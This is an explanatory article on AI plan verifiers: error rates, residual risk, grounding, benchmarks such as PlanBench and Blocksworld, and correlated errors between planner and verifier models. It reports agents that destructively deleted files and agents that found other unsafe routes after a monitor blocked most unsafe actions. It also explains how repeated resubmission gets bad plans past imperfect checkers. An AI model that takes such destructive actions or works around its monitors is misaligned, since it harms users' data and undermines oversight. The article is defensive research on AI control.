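# Using one AI model to check another's plans: how reliable the check is, and whether documents improve it

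## What a plan verifier does and how its mistakes are counted

A plan verifier is an AI model that reads another model's plan and decides whether the plan may go ahead. The arrangement comes from work on AI agents, which are large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) connected to tools that let them run commands, send messages or change records. An agent often writes out its steps before a longer job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's set of tools. The model that writes the plan is the planner. Research papers also call it the generator or solver, and they also call the verifier a judge, critic, classifier or guard.

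*VReAct* (2026) lists self-critique, confidence estimation, reranking and formal proof among the uses of "verification" in the agent literature. Here the word means only that a second model reads a plan before any of it is carried out and decides whether it runs.

Suppose an office asks an agent to free up space on a shared server by clearing out old files. The agent's planner proposes five steps: list every file unopened for a year, pack those files into an archive, copy the archive to a backup disk, delete the originals, and email the staff a summary. The plan is sensible, but if the copy in step three fails without reporting an error, step four destroys the only version of every file on the list.

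Such accidents do happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern that matched them and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* (September 2026) that an agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person reading along could not have stepped in at that speed, which is a large part of the reason to check the plan first.

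### What goes in, what comes out, what happens next

The verifier receives at least the task and the plan. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), it receives only a problem and a proposed solution, writes out some reasoning, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". An operator can also give the verifier rules (what the office allows) and facts (what is on the server).

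Deployed systems usually give the verifier more information. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a fenced-off area of the computer, and must request approval before acting outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent can take over those approvals from the user. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact action awaiting approval, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

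That reviewer judges one action at a time, as do most verifiers now in use, so results from them may not carry over to verifiers of whole plans. The order of steps is easier to judge with the whole plan in view, because a delete command looks the same whether or not a backup came before it. But the plan for the server is written before any step has run, so its verifier has to approve "delete the files on the list" without seeing the list.

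The verifier returns a verdict, often with reasons. An accepted plan goes to execution. A rejected plan normally goes back to the planner with the reasons, and the planner tries again. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this feedback helps on simulated household-robot tasks, using a checking program instead of a second LLM. The small model Qwen3-8B completed 41.2% of the tasks with its first plan. It completed 76.4% when it received the checker's list of failures and could replan, averaging 2.7 attempts per task.

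Designers also cap the number of attempts. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last fifty reviews. In the *VReAct* design, the system abstains once it reaches its limit on rejections, and names the stage that failed. A cap is useful because a planner that keeps resubmitting bad plans will eventually get one past an imperfect verifier, as the arithmetic below shows.

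### Three questions behind one verdict

An operator can put three different questions to a verifier, and a bare "accept" does not reveal which of them it answers.

*Can the plan be executed?* Every step has preconditions, things that must hold before it can run. The checklist in *Prefix Executability* (2026), for example, requires each step to use a tool that exists and supply the arguments it needs. Any value a step relies on must come from the prompt, the known starting state or an earlier step. Authorisations must come before the actions that need them, and no step may update an object that is absent. The server plan fails this check at step three if nobody has connected the backup disk.

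A plan can run without errors and still miss its goal. For example, if the goal is to free disk space, a plan that packs old files into an archive on the same disk and never deletes the originals will run but free no space. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) separates these two kinds of failure in its prompt. The verifier must name the first action whose preconditions fail or, if the plan is executable, the goal conditions it leaves unmet. Verdicts in *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark for planning by language models, have the same form.

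*Does it break a safety rule?* The server plan could run without errors, free the space, and still delete records that the company's lawyers had ordered everyone to keep. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. A plan looks up a reservation, checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. Every call would succeed, but the plan omits a check that the airline's policy also requires, that the customer has not already flown any of the flights. The paper's checker, a proof tool working on a formalised version of the policy, rejects the plan before any call runs.

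Some systems cover all three. The GAVEL checker simulates a plan action by action and returns a verdict that lists inapplicable actions, unmet goals and safety violations separately. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also treats "goal-reaching" and "safe" as independent conditions and requires both.

The distinction matters because a verifier's measured error rate applies only to the question it was tested on, and a different question needs a new test. Lu and colleagues tested verifiers on mathematics, puzzles and general knowledge, where answers are labelled right or wrong. The nearest equivalent for a plan is whether it reaches the goal. OpenAI's reviewer decides whether an action is too dangerous to run, so its approval is not evidence that the action will accomplish anything.

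Safety alone is also a poor measure, since a plan with no steps is perfectly safe. Dantas and colleagues therefore favour the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks an agent completes both correctly and safely. They cite one study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents' safe success rate was below 5% because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study of action-by-action blocking, but it suggests that a high catch rate does not guarantee a high safe success rate.

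### Two kinds of error, and a tangle of names

A *false acceptance* occurs when the verifier accepts a bad plan, meaning one that is wrong or unsafe. The false-acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of bad plans it accepts. A *false rejection* occurs when the verifier rejects a good plan, and the false-rejection rate, *r*, is the share of good plans it rejects. On the shared server, a false acceptance can destroy the office's files, while a false rejection leads to a redraft or an interruption.

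The same verifier's mistakes can give different error rates, depending on the denominator. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), a verifier reviewed finished customer-service episodes in a simulated shop rather than plans, but the counts are unusually clear. The verifier rejected 83 of the 137 episodes that had ended wrongly and 16 of the 92 that had ended correctly. It therefore missed 39% of the bad episodes and rejected 17% of the good ones. The study also reports a "false-pass rate" of 20.96%, which is a different quantity from *a* because it is a share of all episodes. Of the episodes the verifier passed, roughly two in five had ended wrongly.

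"False positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature. Lu and colleagues count a solution as positive when the verifier marks it correct, so a false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) follows the same convention. For Anthropic, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is a harmless action that is blocked. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) likewise uses the term for a valid command that is refused. *E-valuator* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by using "false alarm rate" for the chance of flagging a successful run.

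Other studies report the share of bad cases the checker catches instead of the share it misses. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a "true negative rate", the share of incorrect answers the verifier rejects. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's evaluation of its reviewer, reports "recall", the share of dangerous actions the reviewer denies.

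| Source | Its term | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | false positive rate | false-acceptance rate |
| Lu and colleagues | false negative rate | false-rejection rate |
| Anthropic | false positive rate | false-rejection rate |
| Anthropic | false-negative rate | false-acceptance rate |
| *E-valuator* | false alarm rate | false-rejection rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | true negative rate | 1 − false-acceptance rate |
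| Trębacz and colleagues | recall | 1 − false-acceptance rate |

From here on every figure appears as a false acceptance or a false rejection, whatever its source called it.

### Residual risk

Neither rate gives the number that someone about to run an accepted plan would want, namely the chance that this plan is bad. That is the *residual risk*, the proportion of bad plans among those the verifier has accepted. It depends on *a*, on *r*, and on the *unsafe share*, *u*, the proportion of bad plans among those the planner submits:

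residual risk = *u*·*a* / (*u*·*a* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*))

Residual risk is the share of accepted plans that are bad. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) instead uses a verifier's "precision", the share of accepted answers that are correct, which equals one minus the residual risk.

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of bad plans and rejects 5% of good ones, and it checks 10,000 plans from each of two planners.

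| | Planner with 2% bad plans | Planner with 20% bad plans |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans submitted | 200 | 2,000 |
| Bad plans accepted | 20 | 200 |
| Good plans accepted | 9,310 | 7,600 |
| Residual risk | about 0.2% | about 2.6% |

The odds that an accepted plan is bad thus depend on the planner as well as the verifier. In both columns, the verifier divides the odds of a bad plan by the same factor, (1 − *r*)/*a*, here 9.5. The remaining odds are twelve times higher for the careless planner because they were twelve times higher before the check. A customer who wants to calculate these odds needs to know how often their planner produces bad plans, as well as the error rates the vendor quotes.

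False rejections increase the residual risk, because throwing out good plans leaves bad ones as a larger share of those accepted. If *r* rose from 5% to 50%, the second planner's residual risk would go from 2.6% to 4.8%. A verifier that accepts 95% of good plans and 95% of bad ones does not change the residual risk. Overall accuracy does not reveal this, because a verifier that accepted every plan from the first planner would be right 98% of the time.

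Letting a planner resubmit after a rejection can increase how often it runs a bad plan. With one attempt per job, the second planner runs a bad plan on 2% of jobs. If it redrafts after every rejection until a plan passes, and the new drafts are no better than the old, the figure rises to 2.6%. The risk is higher than this average on jobs where the planner produces only bad plans. With a 10% false-acceptance rate, five attempts at such a job give a 41% chance that the verifier accepts one, assuming its verdicts are independent.

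A false-acceptance rate of 10% is plausible. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer approved 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It rejected 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. They had to create the dangerous cases artificially because ordinary traffic contains so few, so we still lack the unsafe share, the remaining input to the formula. We can't get it from their illustrative snapshot of 720 reviewed actions, 713 approved and 7 denied, because the approval count would look much the same whether the reviewer saw no dangerous actions or failed to catch them.

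The table holds *a* fixed when the planner changes, but the evidence is against this simplification. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more of the errors made by stronger models on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, and Iyengar reports the same pattern for programming problems. If the better planner's mistakes were subtle enough to raise *a* from 10% to 40%, its residual risk would be about 0.9%, which is still lower than the careless planner's but four times the figure in the table.

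### Grounding and retrieval

The rates *a* and *r* depend on both the verifier and its prompt, so one way to try to improve them is to put better material in the prompt. *Grounding* means giving the verifier outside text or facts and asking it to judge by them instead of relying on what it learned in training. For the shared server, this could be the office's retention policy or a current list of folders under legal hold. OpenAI's reviewer works from a written policy that a company can adapt. Work by He and colleagues goes further and turns policy documents into formal rules. An LLM drafts the rules, and people then check them against the policy clause by clause. The strictest form of grounding applies to facts. In *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026), the system commits to a plan only if every precondition is an established fact or follows from established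 facts, so a plausible guess that the backup disk is connected would not count.

*Retrieval* is a way to find that material when there is too much to include all of it. A program searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the plan and adds them to the verifier's prompt. For the server plan, a search for "delete" and "archive" might return the staff handbook's page on file retention and leave out the other three hundred pages. It might also miss a legal department memo about "preserving materials" because the memo contains neither search term, and the verifier would then judge the plan without it.

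## Checking a plan when every needed fact is in the prompt

A verifier can misjudge a plan because a document is missing from its prompt, as with the legal department's memo. It can also misjudge a plan when the prompt contains every fact it needs, namely the starting situation, the rules for every action and the goal. The second case is easier to study because a program can work out the correct verdict, and researchers can compare the model's answer with it.

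### The procedure, worked on four blocks

Planning research describes a situation, or *state*, as a list of the facts that hold in it. Any fact not on the list counts as false. An action can run only if its preconditions are on the list, and its effects are the facts it adds to the list or deletes from it:

next state = current state − facts the action deletes + facts the action adds

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a valid plan, in which every action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. A checker therefore tests the first action's preconditions against the initial state, updates the state with the action's effects, does the same for each later action, and compares the final state with the goal.

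The usual test case is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time. A block is "clear" when nothing is on it and the hand is not holding it. Suppose block C is on block A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to put A on B. A planner proposes four steps.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Do they hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | C on A; A and B on table; B and C clear; hand empty |
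| 1 | Lift C off A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | Yes | Holding C; A and B on table; A and B clear |
| 2 | Put C on B | Holding C, B clear | Yes | C on B; A and B on table; A and C clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | Yes | Holding A; C on B; B on table; C clear |
| 4 | Put A on B | Holding A, B clear | No, C is on B | |

The plan fails at step four because of a mistake in step two, which covered B by putting C on it. If the hand puts C on the table instead, all four steps are legal and the plan reaches its goal.

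Checking only the end state would miss this error. A checker that applied step four anyway would add "A on B" to the list, and the goal would appear to be met. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) makes the same objection to judging agents by their success rates, since an agent can reach its goal after an illegal step.

A program that carries out this procedure correctly is a *sound verifier*, meaning it accepts a plan only if the plan satisfies the formal description of the task. Researchers usually write the description in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and a program called VAL can check plans against it. A verifier can be simple. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks only that each line parses as an action, that the action's preconditions hold, and that the goal holds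 at the end.

A language model has no such list to update, so it has to work out from the text of the plan whether B is still clear at step four. Some kinds of action make this harder than others. Sarrof and colleagues studied whether a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, can learn from short plans to check longer ones. They proved that it can when every effect is certain to change something, as in Blocksworld. Counting is then enough. B started clear, one action has covered it and none has uncovered it, so it is no longer clear.

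Counting doesn't work when an action can leave the state unchanged. A command that makes a folder read-only also runs on a folder that is already read-only, so a verifier has to find the last command that set the folder's permissions. The paper's theory predicts that, for some domains with such actions, what a transformer learns on short plans will not carry over to long ones. Many computer commands behave this way, so plans for office agents may be harder to check than plans for moving blocks.

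### GPT-4 as its own checker

The best-known experiment on self-checking is dated, but it shows how a verifier can make a system worse. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati had a 2023 version of GPT-4 propose solutions and then check them in a separate query. After a rejection, GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then repeated the experiment with sound verifiers replacing GPT-4 as the checker.

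They used three kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The third was Blocksworld, which they also ran in a "Mystery" version that keeps the puzzle's logic but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones, so that an action called "succumb" has "pain" as a precondition.

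| Task | False acceptances | False rejections | Solved, single attempt | Solved, GPT-4 checking | Solved, sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

Self-checking lowered the share of problems solved in three of the four domains, while the sound verifier raised it in all four. The last column shows results when the verifier gave only a verdict. When it also named the first error, the Blocksworld figure rose to 87%, but the figures for the other domains barely changed. Even with no feedback, asking the same question up to 15 times and letting the sound verifier pick out a correct answer solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems and 40% of the colouring problems.

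GPT-4 erred mainly by rejecting correct answers. In graph colouring, it accepted only 6.5% of the wrong colourings, but it also rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Of the 30 colourings it accepted, 25 were wrong, a residual risk of 83%.

The Mystery results suggest that GPT-4 was not following the procedure. Renaming the actions does not affect a program such as VAL, but it raised GPT-4's false-rejection rate from 15.5% to 97.1%. Its written criticisms were also unreliable. Stechly and colleagues found that it often misreported whether preconditions held, and that it objected to links that did not exist in the networks. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equaled 24 but still marked it wrong.

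The same model wrote and checked every answer here, so it may have accepted some wrong answers because it made the same errors in checking as in writing. The next section covers this possibility.

### Newer models, and the cost of translation

By 2025 the direct check had become far more accurate. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at JPMorgan, 2025) tested two OpenAI models on a simplified version of the PlanBench verification task, in which the model only has to decide whether a plan is valid. The paper compared asking the model for a verdict directly with having it translate the plan into a formal model, which a program called a model checker then judged.

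The false-acceptance rates below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that the paper reports. All the error rates leave out undecided cases.

| Method | False acceptances | False rejections | Undecided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 2.9% | 32.0% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5, direct verdict | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, translation | 40% | 54% | 34.6% | 52.1% |
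| GPT-5, translation | 0.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 95.9% |

GPT-5 scored 99.6% even with reasoning effort set to "low". PlanBench had been public for about three years by then, so the model's training data may have included similar problems. Still, the claim that language models cannot check formal plans no longer holds for plans of this kind.

The formal route did worse, even though the model checker doesn't make reasoning mistakes, because errors enter when the language model translates the case for it. The language model has to turn each fact into a true-or-false variable, set the starting values, write every action as a change that occurs only if its preconditions hold, put the actions in order, and state the goal as a formula. A syntax error in any of these steps leaves the case undecided. An operator who runs only accepted plans has to treat undecided ones as rejected, and counted that way,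 GPT-5's translations led to the rejection of about one sound plan in eight.

A translation can also run without errors but misdescribe the problem. In the block example, suppose the model omits the rule that putting C on B makes B no longer clear. The checker will then correctly prove that the four-step plan works under rules where a covered block is still clear. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully matching the original plan. A "sound" checker guarantees only that its verdict follows from the formal description, so someone still has to make sure the description is accurate.

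Other measurements also point to the translation as the weak step. Dantas and colleagues cite the Planetarium benchmark, on which most model-written PDDL was syntactically valid but only 24.8% to 34.2% was correct in meaning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on eight kinds of planning question. On plan validation, Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1% when it reasoned in words and 55.4% when it had to write a Python program that encoded the problem and explored its states. Across all eight kinds of question, the program got the states right for only 325 of 1,040 items, but it answered all 325 correctly.

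A formal description is therefore most useful to an operator when a person writes or checks it once and many plans are then tested against it. Having a model write a new description for every plan reintroduces the error each time.

Huang and colleagues also offer a reason why plan checking improved so quickly. Larger models and longer written reasoning helped with plan validation and with questions about a single step, such as what an action changes. They helped much less with questions about whether a state can be reached. This matters when the planner has been given an impossible task, because recognising that no plan could work is harder for a verifier than checking a particular plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that models recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of episodes, though some of the models they tested were old.

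The models Huang and colleagues tested, many of them small, were also more accurate at plan validation when the questions were yes-or-no. Their average accuracy was about 26 percentage points higher than on open questions, where they had to produce the answer themselves. Part of that gap is luck, because a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A high score on yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't show that a model can find the faulty step in a plan.

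Late-2026 results from working agents are less impressive than GPT-5's score on PlanBench. *Prefix Executability* used GPT-5.4 both to write and to check plans for simulated airline and retail service tasks. With a validation budget of five, the verifier raised the executability score by 0.006 (uncertainty range −0.018 to 0.030) and added about 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds. There may have been few errors to catch, since an agent using the same model without a separate plan verifier already scored 0.95 on that measure. Validation did help consistently on two other tool-use benchmarks in the same study.

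Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues likewise saw no improvement when they added a critic to agents that choose their actions one at a time. The critic had many errors to catch, since these agents completed at most 40% of the solvable tasks and most of their failed runs ended at an action whose preconditions did not hold.

At least one recent small model still has trouble keeping track of changes. In *As Expected?* (2026), Qwen3.6-Flash wrote a prediction of what an action would do, then judged whether the outcome matched. It was right in 202 of 232 easy cases but only 44 of 68 hard ones, where it had to interpret how objects and their relations had changed. It had the advantage of being shown the outcome, which a plan verifier has to work out beforehand.

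### Plans in everyday language

Most plans that agents write look more like recipes than PDDL. They don't list the preconditions for each step, so the verifier has to supply them from general knowledge. Tests that use these plans therefore don't have every needed fact in the prompt.

In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues gave four models 100 action sequences from TEACh, a collection of household tasks such as making a sandwich. The models had to flag redundant or contradictory steps and note any missing ones. They caught 68% to 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, and 85% to 100% of the steps they flagged were errors. DeepSeek-R1 raised no false alarms but missed the most errors, while OpenAI's o4-mini missed the fewest. A rule-based program caught only 22% of the errors.

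These figures are for individual steps, but a verifier has to accept or reject a whole plan. If a judge misses a quarter of the bad steps and its misses are independent, it will wrongly accept a quarter of the plans with one bad step but only about 6% of those with two. The sequences also came from people controlling a simulated robot, and many of the errors merely wasted time. Missing an error like an unneeded trip to the fridge is less serious than missing a step that deletes an archive.

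The judges tended to overlook an object that someone picked up early and used much later. They also flagged useful preparation as redundant and objected when a plate served two purposes. All three mistakes come from losing the connection between distant steps, as in the block plan.

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and newer test, which uses 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow. In the exercise closest to plan checking, the researchers replaced one step with a similar step from another procedure in the same category, and the model had to find the replacement. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found it in 71.1% of procedures, and GPT-5.6-sol in 66.5%. The models were told that exactly one step was wrong, information that a real verifier does not have.

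Putting shuffled steps back in order was harder. GPT-5.6-sol recovered the original order for 63.0% of procedures, though the scoring accepted only wikiHow's order, so some orders marked wrong would have worked. Its score fell from 86.8% with two steps to 33.1% with nine or more. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash got better at finding the planted step as procedures got longer, from 68.5% at four steps to 80.3% at nine or more, perhaps because more correct steps make the odd one stand out.

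Some of the models' apparent failures may come from errors in the procedures themselves. When Rahmani and colleagues had people review 200 of the procedures, a majority of reviewers judged 81.5% to be correct.

The same project reports error rates, which are rare, for a model judging whole plans in plain language. GPT-5 read 200 model-written plans and looked for any flaw serious enough to defeat the goal. One plan for turning ordinary flour into cake flour, for instance, included repeated sifting but left out the cornstarch. Measured against the majority verdict of three human reviewers, GPT-5 accepted 12.9% of the flawed plans and rejected 16.2% of the sound ones. It would probably have done worse without wikiHow's own steps to compare against, and an agent's verifier will seldom have such a model answer.

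This result is far from GPT-5's 0.5% on PlanBench. The tests differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but a likely one is that PlanBench lists what every action requires, while wikiHow leaves most of it out. Even the human reviewers did not always agree on what counted as a serious flaw.

One response is to have the planner specify what counts as success. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VERIMAP, a system in which the planner splits a job into subtasks and writes tests for each, some as Python code and some as instructions to a language model. The researchers compared this with a generic LLM verifier that saw only the subtask's instructions. Both systems check each subtask's output after it has run, so the results are indirect evidence about checking plans.

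On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, the generic verifier wrongly passed 71.6% and wrongly failed none. These figures appear to be shares of all tasks. The system's programs were wrong on 71.6% of tasks, so the verifier seems to have passed every wrong program. With the planner's tests, wrong passes fell to 23.0% of tasks, but wrong failures rose to 21.6%. If these are shares of all tasks, the tests accepted about 39% of the wrong programs and rejected about 53% of the right ones.

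Tests helped less where the work was harder to express as code. On a question-answering benchmark, where nearly all the tests were instructions in words, the share of wrong passes was 21.2%, slightly higher than the generic verifier's 18.8%. On olympiad mathematics, the share fell from 65.4% with the generic verifier to 55.4% with tests, but mostly because the system's answers improved. The system still got 58.8% of the problems wrong, and its tests seem to have passed nearly all of those wrong answers.

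### Limits, and gates that need no language model

Many safety rules limit a running total, such as the milligrams of a drug taken in 24 hours or the dollars spent in a week. To apply one, a verifier has to identify which earlier actions fall inside the period and add up their amounts. Nguyen found in *VerAct* that having language models check their own actions against such constraints made performance 41% worse. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the problems and arithmetic for 33.5%. With a symbolic program as the checker, the agents succeeded in 80.1% of episodes and broke no constraints, across 28,080 episodes with four models. Agents succeeded in only 15.4% of episodes with guardrails that had a model generate the checking code.

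A limit of this kind, like many preconditions, is easy to program once someone has written it down. SAGE, a household-robot planner (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026, *SAGE*), includes a gate of about 250 lines of Python that calls no language model. The gate follows the block-stacking procedure but tracks only where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. The robot must have found an object and have an empty hand before it picks something up, and it must have opened a container before it puts something inside. The gate stops at the first violation and returns a specific reason, such as a pick-up with no search before it.

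The check took 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a small computer of the type that robots carry. Over 38 simulated tasks and four models, the gate blocked 206 actions that violated a precondition. For a planner with no other safeguards, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by about 11 percentage points. The simulator applied its own rules, independently of the gate. For planners that already had more structure, the gains were smaller and not statistically significant.

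Bui and colleagues report that, on an independent benchmark, the gate made plans shorter and helped small models write executable ones, but did not increase how often the plans achieved their goals. Executability fell slightly for the largest model tested. Of the three questions from the first section, such a gate checks whether the plan can run, and it checks whether the plan is safe only if someone has written the safety rules into it.

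Programs can also fix what they reject. The checker that Wang and colleagues built derives some repairs from its rules. For example, when a robot fails to grasp an object because it is out of reach, the checker inserts a step to walk there. In the pilot study for *VReAct*, checks written as ordinary code produced eight of the nine corrections without extra model calls. The study was small and its tasks were short, but it supports using code to check whatever the operator can state exactly and the language model to check the rest.

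Someone has to write the rules for each new setting, although this may take less work than expected. A program working without human help recovered 14 of SAGE's 16 rules from logs of which actions had succeeded and failed, and 13 of the 16 in houses it had not seen before.

Missing facts are a harder problem for these programs. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) gives the example of a plan to cook on a stove when the description doesn't say whether the stove works. A checker that treats every unlisted fact as false has to reject even a sensible plan. The paper proposes a checker that can return "unknown". For the server plan, "unknown" would be the correct answer to whether the backup disk is connected, and the operator would then have to check the connection before step four deletes the originals.

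## Why two models miss the same error

A checker that can answer "unknown" at least shows that nobody has confirmed the backup disk is there. Two language models may both treat it as present. The planner then writes the copy step, the verifier accepts it, and the operator gets no warning. How often this happens depends on how many errors each model makes and how many of those errors are on the same items.

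### The rate of shared errors

Suppose two models judge the same list of false statements. The first accepts a share *p*₁ of them and the second a share *p*₂. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, the share that both accept is *p*₁·*p*₂. With error rates of 10% and 5%, that is 0.5%. Much of the appeal of a second check comes from multiplying the error rates in this way.

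Different models' errors are seldom independent, so the calculation needs another term. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive it from the definition of correlation. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a false statement and 0 when it rejects one, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second model. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ are *p*₁ and *p*₂. Their product is 1 only when both models err, so the average of the product is the rate of shared errors. Subtracting *p*₁·*p*₂ from that average gives the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of *E*₁ and *E*₂ gives the error correlation, ρ. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so rearranging gives:

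rate of shared errors = *p*₁·*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))·√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The rate can't exceed the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂, because two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. It must be above zero when the error rates add up to more than 100%. If two models each accept 60% of a set of false statements, their errors must overlap on at least 20% of the statements. In just over half of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons of models' yes-or-no outputs, a bias toward yes pushed the sum above 100%.

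For error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives the following results.

| Error correlation | Both models accept | Share of the more accurate model's errors that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 44% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 57% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 100% |

The maximum is below 1 because one model makes twice as many errors as the other, so their errors can't all coincide. The two middle values are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured between and within model families. Even a correlation of 0.26 more than quadruples the rate of shared errors.

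### When one of the models wrote the plan

The formula describes two models judging items that neither of them wrote. A planner writes the plans that the verifier judges, so every unsafe plan that reaches the verifier is already the planner's error. The share of submitted plans that are both unsafe and accepted is *u*·*a*, where *u* is the unsafe share and *a* is the false-acceptance rate. The correlation between the two models' errors needs no separate term because its effect is already included in *a*.

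In the worked example, the second model accepts 5% of all the false statements but 22% of those that the first model accepts. Similarly, a vendor who tests a verifier on assorted errors could honestly quote a false-acceptance rate of 5%, although the verifier misses 22% of the errors that one customer's planner makes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore requires that tests use the generator's own errors, not synthetic ones or another model's.

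The planner's wording can also sway the verifier's verdict, as the next section describes. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output than when both judge fixed claims, but they did not test this.

Shared errors also limit what an operator gains by asking again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* gives each bad output its own probability of acceptance, which may differ widely from one output to the next. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of bad plans overall. If every bad plan has a one-in-ten chance of passing each time, requiring two acceptances cuts the false-acceptance rate to 1%, and requiring three cuts it to 0.1%. But if the verifier always accepts the same tenth of the bad plans and always rejects the rest, the rate stays at 10% however many times the operator asks. The same is true of several different verifiers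 that all accept the same bad plans. Real verifiers presumably fall between these extremes, and a single overall error rate doesn't show where.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Some systems used only two programs and treated disagreement as a sign of error. The Airbus A310, for example, ran two programs on different microprocessors to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. Such designs work only if the programs fail on different inputs.

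Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

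Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when their angle is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Different teaching doesn't seem to have helped, because the shared faults in the first analysis all involved programs from both universities.

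*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures partly to ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson had cleaned up the specification after an earlier experiment, and they thought that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in it. If they were right, that is worse for plan checking, since a clearer task description can prevent a misreading but won't help much with a mistake that people make because the problem is hard.

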